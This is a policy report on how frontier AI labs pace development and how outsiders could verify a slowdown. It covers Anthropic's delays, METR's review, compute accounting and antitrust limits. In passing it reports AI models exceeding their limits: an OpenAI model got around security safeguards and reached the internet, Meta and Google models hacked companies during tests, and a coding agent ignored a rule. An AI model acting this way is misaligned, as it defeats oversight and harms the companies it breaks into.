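These reasons are not equally good. Unclear thresholds are a serious problem for any promise that depends on a capability test. Anthropic had dealt with this by adding safeguards early, which was practical because they were fairly cheap. A pause is far more expensive, so a company will want to be surer that it has crossed the threshold before it starts one. That is a reason to define a better trigger, but Anthropic also removed the commitment to pause.

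The point about impossible safeguards is weaker, because the pledge was written for that situation. If Anthropic could not protect a model, it was supposed to stop building stronger ones. The stronger objection is that Anthropic would fall behind its rivals if it stopped alone. It had rivals in 2023 too, but it then expected governments to be coordinating safeguards before the strictest levels applied. That forecast was wrong, and the pledge depended on it more than readers of the first version might have realised.

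Critics were more concerned about trust. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who had popularised if-then commitments, argued for the change and now considers specific commitments of this kind a mistake. He was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation about it, and had told him to hold the company to it. If his account is right, staff were promising more than the company was prepared to guarantee.

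In Anthropic's favour, it explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at other labs. It also made the change before the pledge required it to stop anything. But it gave rivals and governments no notice period in which to respond. Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May, whereas the first version lasted more than a year.

The February version also sets a threshold for dangerous research automation, with a working definition of a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The estimate also has a different baseline, so it does not prove that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, though the company may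 be close. Crossing it would commit the company to stronger monitoring, more ambitious security research and an outside review, but not to pausing or slowing down.

### The stops and delays of 2026

The labs slowed down in several ways later that year, mostly without a published rule requiring it. The table draws on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, and reports by Lotz and Tech Trenches. In every case, the company could decide when to end the measure.

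| What the company did | Announced beforehand? | Trigger | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | No | An internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet | "Real", according to OpenAI, which gave no figure |
| OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | No | Safety concerns among its researchers | Sales of a finished model |
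| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models (autumn) | Apparently not | Filters against misuse needed improvement | Sales, with no figure |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining (November to January) | Partly, in its October prospectus | No incident; it raised its own standard | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait (30 November) | Yes, for future models | The end of training for each model that advances the frontier | Two weeks without that model in capability research |

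OpenAI paused some training in response to the July attack on Hugging Face, and paused again in September in response to another escape. A lab that stops after an incident deserves some credit, but outsiders can infer little from that about what it will do after the next one. In its November essay, OpenAI described the September pause as time for "safety and security work", but did not say how long it lasted or what conditions had to be met before training could resume. By early December the company's latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, so either the pause was fairly short or that model had finished most of its training beforehand.

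Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the more impressive decision. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and gave up the months in which it could have earned that money back. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. A company also has selfish reasons not to sell a model that does not follow its instructions, because customers would complain and victims might sue.

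Similar incidents at other labs had different consequences. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test run by the security start-up Irregular. It later said it had delayed Muse by several months for safety work. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May, but Google reported this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's report doesn't mention a pause after the break-ins. A shared rule requiring a halt after an escape would have applied equally to these cases.

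In 2022 Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, though no incident had prompted the delay and no published rule required it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Many people who worked on AI safety took the delay as a sign that the company would put safety before money. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the magazine that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", since the race he had hoped to avoid began anyway.

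### From a conditional pledge to a delay

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This condition kept it from falling behind by slowing down alone, but it also let any rival prevent the slowdown by refusing. Tech Trenches called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one of the rivals would never agree. The offer still had some value if the labs were in an assurance game, where each needs to hear that the others are willing. But it didn't require any of them to change its plans.

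Anthropic went further in the autumn by delaying pretraining unilaterally. It first disclosed the delay in the October prospectus, where it gave the purpose as protecting its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who steals them has the model. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei gave the dates and added a second purpose, improving alignment.

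WPXI reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese lab. The actual loss should be smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

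The share price doesn't show what the delay cost either. Two things could explain why Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or even help the business, and funds that track the global indexes of the provider MSCI had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding the company at the close of trading. Tech Trenches acknowledges that nobody can separate the two effects.

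Anthropic used the time partly to improve security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that, besides fixing the 18,000 flaws, the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. The more than 100 additional people moving to safety projects include some of the company's senior technical team leaders. This may be a better sign of commitment than the delay alone, because capability work slows while experienced people are away from it, though the effect will be brief if they return in January. A company that cared only about protecting its trade secrets would also have reason to make many of the security improvements.

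Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. The Straits Times reports that the company has since paused general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. The internal delay may affect the pace of research more, because staff cannot use a model widely to build its successor until the company deploys it internally.

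The main weakness of the delay is its end date. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January, but it has not published criteria for satisfactory progress. It could keep its promise whether it began pretraining on schedule with the safety work half done or waited until March. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm the dates.

A promise about inspection has produced quicker results. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. In October the company agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR published its findings on 5 November, 54 days after the pledge. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers reported that Anthropic was speeding up, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz still considers the pledge only partly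 kept because of the limits on evaluators' access.

### The 14-day wait

The waiting period is the closest thing Anthropic has to a rule for future slowdowns. Each time the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff must wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. He has recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

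The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose it would let Anthropic work 20% faster than the previous model does. In 14 days with the previous model, researchers do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over 2 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 7 days. The rule therefore has little effect while each generation helps only slightly and more effect as self-improvement speeds up, which is sensible for a rule meant to act as a brake.

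Even so, a 14-day wait would slow a lab only slightly. A lab that finishes a frontier model every three months would lose 7 days out of about 91 in the second case, or roughly 8%. Amodei claims only that the wait is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Anthropic decides both which models advance the frontier and which safety projects are exempt, so it could avoid the rule without openly breaking it. For example, it could use a new model to clean up training data and call this alignment work. The company could close some of these loopholes by publishing a list of exempt projects after each wait. It has named no penalty for a breach, so it would lose little except some of its reputation if it ended the experiment.

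### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

In November 2025 OpenAI wanted research to inform global decisions, such as whether to slow AI development to study systems capable of recursive self-improvement. It also said labs should agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce "race dynamics" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). It named no event that would make OpenAI itself slow down.

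On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people, which could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Labs would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman favoured measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests, and they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

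The limit on superiority goes further than most safety proposals because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman argue that a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, whatever its goals. If they are right, success in alignment research would not by itself justify building the most powerful systems as fast as possible.

The ceiling is barely a commitment yet, though. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The essay also gives governments no specific role. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.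 Announcing it did not oblige OpenAI to stop or delay anything, so the company's only sacrifice so far is publishing perplexity scores that competitors would like to see.

In the one sentence of the essay that sounds like a promise, OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. It thinks every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Hours earlier, Amodei had similarly written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Neither company has said what evidence would convince it that this point had come.

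Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his objection is mainly to pausing alone, and better agreements could overcome it. Otherwise, he should explain why the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even when nobody else is racing.

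## How outsiders could check that a laboratory has slowed down

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company delayed pretraining. No outsider had seen the original November start date, and none will see training begin in January. Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for either date.

The newsletter still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus and could face legal trouble if the statement was false. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't let outsiders check the dates of the delay.

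To confirm the delay, an observer would need evidence that Anthropic planned to start in November and did not start before January. Logs of the company's chip use could show whether a large run began early. The original plan is harder to establish because the November start never happened. An observer would want documents that staff wrote before anyone proposed a delay, such as chip reservations and budgets, since a company could later write a schedule that made any start look late.

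Even then, the observer would know only that one training run started late. To find out whether the lab as a whole had slowed down, the observer would also have to look at its research and how fast its models were improving.

### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He considers this the step that would make promises about pace verifiable. Access to the training process matters most for this, because outsiders can learn little from a finished model about when the lab began training it or which research projects have used it.

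Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is helpful but overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor has legal authority and an AI evaluator is there only by the lab's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most labs an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They add that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only later, so evaluators might gain binding powers in the same way.

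By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators but, according to Mowshowitz, had not yet given them full access. Google and Meta have at least given outsiders access for a narrower study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from gaps marked in the report.

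### METR's review of Anthropic

METR had a harder time publishing what it learned about speed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best available test of what evaluators can establish. Strictly speaking, it did not fulfil Amodei's pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the work began well before the pledge and is separate from it.

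The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they saw information including test scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, computing use, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics.

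METR's researchers mainly measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all their evidence together, the researchers thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

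They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by October, but called this guess very uncertain.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate improvement on real work because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic. The estimate could also prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

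Readers cannot assess most of this evidence themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept only the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could help other labs speed up. A lab would give the same reason for keeping its capability research private. It is a good reason, but it makes a careful lab least willing to publish the evidence people most need to judge its pace. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

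The review was still a useful check on Anthropic's own account. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company did not believe in August that its models had reached its threshold of two years' progress in one. It then estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in September and 1.7 times in October. These estimates are consistent with METR's 1.9, which is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

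METR disagreed with the August report's tone and thought the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

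A review like this can correct a lab's account of itself, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the findings. Anthropic released two more models four days after METR published them.

The same method could not confirm a six-week delay either. Losing six weeks out of 52 would cut a year's progress by at most 12%, which would lower an estimate of 1.9 to about 1.7. The confidence interval is several times wider than that difference. Evaluators would need the lab's training logs to verify a short delay.

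### Accounting for computing power

A frontier training run is hard to hide from someone who can inspect the data centre. It occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and the chips constantly exchange updates to the model they are training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could use this to show that no such run had taken place:

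1. Inspectors count the chips and make sure that none leave unnoticed.
2. The operator keeps a register of every job the chips perform.
3. Inspectors run some of those jobs again in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
4. They subtract the hours they have verified from the total. If too few hours remain for a forbidden training run, the operator cannot have carried one out on those chips.

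Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors verify that 190 million went to customers and permitted research, 26 million remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden run that needs 60 million.

Better algorithms weaken this result over time. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given capability every 8 months, a run that reaches the same capability will need only 15 million chip-hours after 16 months, which is less than the unexplained total. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit or verify a larger share of the work.

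Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on governments that might cheat on a treaty, and they consider this kind of verification difficult. Few data centres are secure enough that both sides would trust them to rerun secret work. Labs are also learning to spread one training run across several sites, so inspectors might have to watch clusters as small as 5,000 chips. One of the more promising ideas is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a link to the outside that is only fast enough to send text to customers, and too slow for a large training run. Most of the methods need years of development. A lab that invites inspectors in would be easier to check than a hostile state, especially if it let them read its code.

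Small experiments are much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, can supply. Eight chips would be 0.008% of the total in the invented lab above. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Inside a known lab, the chips would be easy to find, but an experiment on eight of them would look much like thousands of legitimate jobs.

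Researchers eventually need more computing power because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements change in value as the training run grows. An inspector who watches only the larger tests would therefore miss most of the early work but could still see the lab preparing to use it. So compute accounting is a good way to check a promise to delay pretraining, but not a promise to do less research.

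### Perplexity and other public scores

Labs could also publish how capable their models are, so that outsiders can see whether progress has slowed. OpenAI's proposal relies partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Suppose a passage continues with the words "rain fell all night", and two models give these probabilities to each word before they see it:

| Word | Older model | Newer model |
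|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| fell | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| all | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Multiplying each column gives 0.01 for the older model and 0.081 for the newer one. The fourth roots of these numbers, about 0.32 and 0.53, are a kind of average probability per word. Perplexity is 1 divided by that average, so the older model scores 3.2 and the newer one 1.9. A score of 3.2 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among 3.2 equally likely words. The scores OpenAI published appear to be logarithms of perplexity, which in this example would be 1.15 and 0.63.

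The measure is attractive because it gives a smooth score rather than a count of passed tests, and nobody has to write exam questions. But two labs can't compare their figures directly, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total logarithmic score of 80. If one lab's system divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, the labs will report 0.8 and 1.0. They could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

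The choice of text is a bigger problem. OpenAI used its own code, which other labs cannot see and which its models may predict more easily because they have trained on similar code. An independent tester could keep a private collection of new writing and code and run every lab's models on it. The tester would also have to use the version of each model that has had only pretraining, since later training can make a model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text.

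A lab could also submit a weaker model than the one its staff use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a protected part of the chip, which accepts only code that both sides have approved and keeps the model and the test questions secret. The tester could then confirm that the tested model is the same one the staff use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a determined attack by a government, but a voluntary scheme between a lab and its evaluator may not need that much protection.

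Public scores mislead most when they cover only released models, because a lab could then appear to slow down just by releasing less. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the internal models.

Benchmark scores also stop rising once models can answer all the questions, which can be mistaken for a slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If they are right, public scores will become less useful for judging a lab's pace.

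### Watching the research itself

Limits on chips and training runs leave researchers free to look for better methods, and Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how inspectors could check limits on that research. He assumes an international ban on some kinds of AI research and leaves open which kinds. Of the 28 methods he lists, those for known organisations are the most relevant to a lab that has publicly promised to slow down. Several have been used in other fields:

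| Method | How it would work at a lab | Existing parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Outsiders work full-time inside the lab and look for banned research | US nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
| AI code review | An AI system reads the lab's code and reports only possible violations | Programmers use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws |
| Monitoring software | Inspectors oversee software on researchers' work devices | Companies use similar software to prevent leaks |
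| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers about their work | Chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Employees who report a violation receive a share of the fine | The US financial regulator pays 10–30% and has paid over $2 billion since 2010 |

If an AI reviewed the lab's code, inspectors could check a great deal of work without learning the lab's secrets, which might make redactions like those in METR's report less necessary. But inspectors would need to know that the lab had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI. Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that no banned research is under way. One dishonest manager could then not vouch for the whole company alone, and employees would have a reason to ask questions before signing.

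Inspectors can also check a lab's claims against the performance of its next model. If a lab claims to have done only safety research for six months, but its next model matches the previous one's capability with half the computing power, inspectors should ask where the improvement came from. Scher lists tests for such unexplained gains among his methods.

He estimates that tens of thousands of people at most frontier companies and elsewhere have the skills that matter, which is few enough to monitor. AI systems that do research will be harder to count, because anyone who has a capable model can copy it. Still, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. A lab whose agents do most of its experiments could keep a complete log of their work and show it to an evaluator.

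Scher lists possible methods but has not tested whether they work together at a real lab. He acknowledges that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Employees might reasonably refuse to let a foreign inspector read their screens to enforce a voluntary promise. A lab could begin with resident auditors, staff statements and protection for whistleblowers, which are less intrusive for employees.

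### Who decides what counts as safety work

Most plans for slowing down exempt safety research, so even an inspector who knows exactly what every researcher is doing has to decide whose work is exempt. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company itself decides which projects qualify. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge the boundary between safety and capability work, but has not said that anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs use the new model, or publish the log.

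When a team stops a model from finding shortcuts that earn high scores in training without completing the task, the model becomes more trustworthy. It may also become more capable, because training now rewards only real success. The project qualifies for the exemption if the test is the team's purpose, but may not if the test is the project's effect. A lab can easily claim a good purpose, and nobody can measure the effect until the work is finished.

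A lab that wanted to keep its pace could exploit uncertainty about what counts as safety work without breaking any rule. Suppose it uses 70 units of computing power for capability research and 30 for safety, and promises to halve the amount used for capability research. If it first reclassifies 20 of the 70 units as safety work, it has only 50 left to halve. It then reports 25 units of capability research but still uses 45, a reduction of about 36% instead of the promised 50%.

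The lab might also exploit the rule's timing or definitions without breaking it, so an evaluator who checked only for compliance would miss the problem. If a waiting period begins when training ends, staff may be able to use a nearly finished model in the weeks before. They could also spend the wait preparing experiments to run on the first permitted day. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, the lab could make a series of small improvements and claim that none was large enough to count. And if the rule limits large training runs, researchers could put more effort into reinforcement learning.

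By reviewing a random sample of projects, evaluators can make it risky for a lab to relabel capability research as safety work. If 20 of a lab's 200 exempt projects are really capability research, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If evaluators recognise only half of the mislabelled projects they review, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 65%. They would do better if teams had to describe their projects before starting, since it is harder to invent a safety purpose in advance than to find one in the results.

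Software could enforce part of the boundary. Tech Trenches, which draws on daily work with coding agents, reports that one ignored a written rule twice and concludes that only limits built into the code can be trusted. A lab could apply the same principle to its staff by restricting a new model to approved projects and logging each use. The evaluator would approve the list of projects and read the log. The lab could also keep the results of exempt projects out of capability training until the wait is over, which would reduce the benefit of mislabelling work as exempt.

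Someone still has to decide whether doubtful projects count as safety or capability research. The lab knows its own research best but gains the most from counting projects as safety research. An outside evaluator has less reason to do so, but may need the lab's help to understand a project and its goodwill to keep on-site access. For a 14-day wait, the evaluator could treat every doubtful project as capability research, because a genuine safety team would lose at most two weeks and could ask for an exception in an emergency. In a year-long slowdown, the same default could delay much of the safety research that the extra time was meant for.

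## Why one laboratory cannot easily slow down alone

Outside evaluators could confirm that a lab had slowed down, but the lab would still fall behind rivals that had not. It would also keep paying for chips it had ordered years ahead. If it asked its American competitors to slow down too, they could all end up in court, and even a lawful agreement among them would not bind anyone in China.

### Rivals a few months apart

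In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs wrote in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down by itself, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

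The statement does not commit anyone to slowing down. A July copy lists 1,171 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Two months later, Zhao's chief executive, Zuckerberg, rejected an industry-wide slowdown, so a senior scientist's signature does not reliably indicate company policy.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the statement, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that each lab knows the others are worried, and knows that the others know it is worried too. A public list of worried chief scientists helps if each lab would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same, but not if each would race whatever the others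 did.

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and pauses for five months. If its closest rival keeps its pace, the rival will be two months ahead when the lab starts again.

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models while it held back. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an openly hostile account of Amodei's November essay. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". By early December OpenAI's latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra,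 which has a high rating for self-improvement, as Diario TI notes.

These releases don't show that Anthropic's caution made anyone else speed up. Google had trained its models before Amodei announced the delay to pretraining on 30 November, and Anthropic itself released two models on 9 November. How far the delay sets Anthropic back should become clearer when the next generation comes out, because that generation includes the model Anthropic postponed.

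In OpenAI's November essay, Altman and Brockman similarly complained that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They want shared standards so that a more cautious lab is not at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees much the same view in Anthropic's share prospectus. On his reading, the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but thinks the rest of pacing has to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a small exception.

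### Investors and the cost of chips

Labs commit to buying computing power years before they know how fast they will want to develop AI. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI under agreements that run into 2029. These agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

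Estimates of the total differ widely. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, puts Anthropic's agreements at $475 billion over the next decade and says that the company cannot cancel most of them. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two estimates may cover different agreements.

At $3.1 billion a month, six weeks of SpaceXAI's chips cost Anthropic about $4.3 billion, whether or not it trains a new model on them. Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, so the money it pays this rival lab need not be wasted. A larger danger is that sales stop growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. According to the prospectus, slow growth could leave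 the company short of cash and increase the risk of defaults.

A six-week delay is far too short to cause this. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. That money would cover the SpaceXAI payments for about 42 months. A slowdown of a year or two would be harder to afford if customers left for better models, because those payments alone equal about 55% of the company's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

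Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The shares fell below their offer price of $83 the following week but had recovered to $98.85 early on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A listed company's managers see investors' opinion of their decisions in the share price every day. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so it does not yet face this daily judgment, but its private backers also want a return.

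Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus describes risks, though companies that go public usually list every danger they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors. It also warns that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that a serious accident at any lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A shareholder who takes these last two risks seriously has a financial reason to accept some delay.

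Anthropic's business plan, however, makes slowing down harder. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who bought shares on that basis would see a long-lasting limit on self-improvement as a change of plan. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could ...".

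Shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to speed up. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with its stated public purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, the directors' decision on that balance stands if they were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

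A six-week delay to protect a model from theft would easily pass this test, but so would a decision to go faster if the directors thought that staying ahead served humanity. The law allows them to slow down but doesn't require it, and the public has no right to sue if they don't. Mowshowitz adds that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of shares, so the pace depends more on them than on new investors. Investors still have some influence because a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments may need to raise more money, and because staff who hold shares care about the share price.

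Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, thinks only regulation can change these incentives and that the industry shouldn't police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it complains about. A lab could reduce the pressure by negotiating better contracts. If its next chip agreement let it defer payments during a safety halt, or rent the capacity to somebody else, stopping would cost less. The supplier would presumably charge for that right, and the price would be a good measure of how seriously the lab wanted the option to stop.

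### Antitrust law

If the labs all slowed down together, none would lose its place and each could tell its investors that competitors were waiting too. But American law is suspicious of competitors who agree to do less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out the problem, which goes roughly like this:

1. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A lab that slows down by its own decision has not made an agreement.
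2. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means that they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms.
3. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", so the companies don't get to argue that theirs was justified. Price-fixing is one kind, and limiting output is another.
4. Labs that agree to stop developing and releasing models are, in form, agreeing to limit their output.
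5. If a court accepts that description, the labs lose, even if the pause made everyone safer.

A court might be more lenient. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that it ordinarily condemns limits on output as illegal per se, but the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college sports can't exist without some agreement between the teams. Labs could similarly argue that nobody can develop the most powerful AI safely without some coordination, although the Court still ruled against the NCAA.

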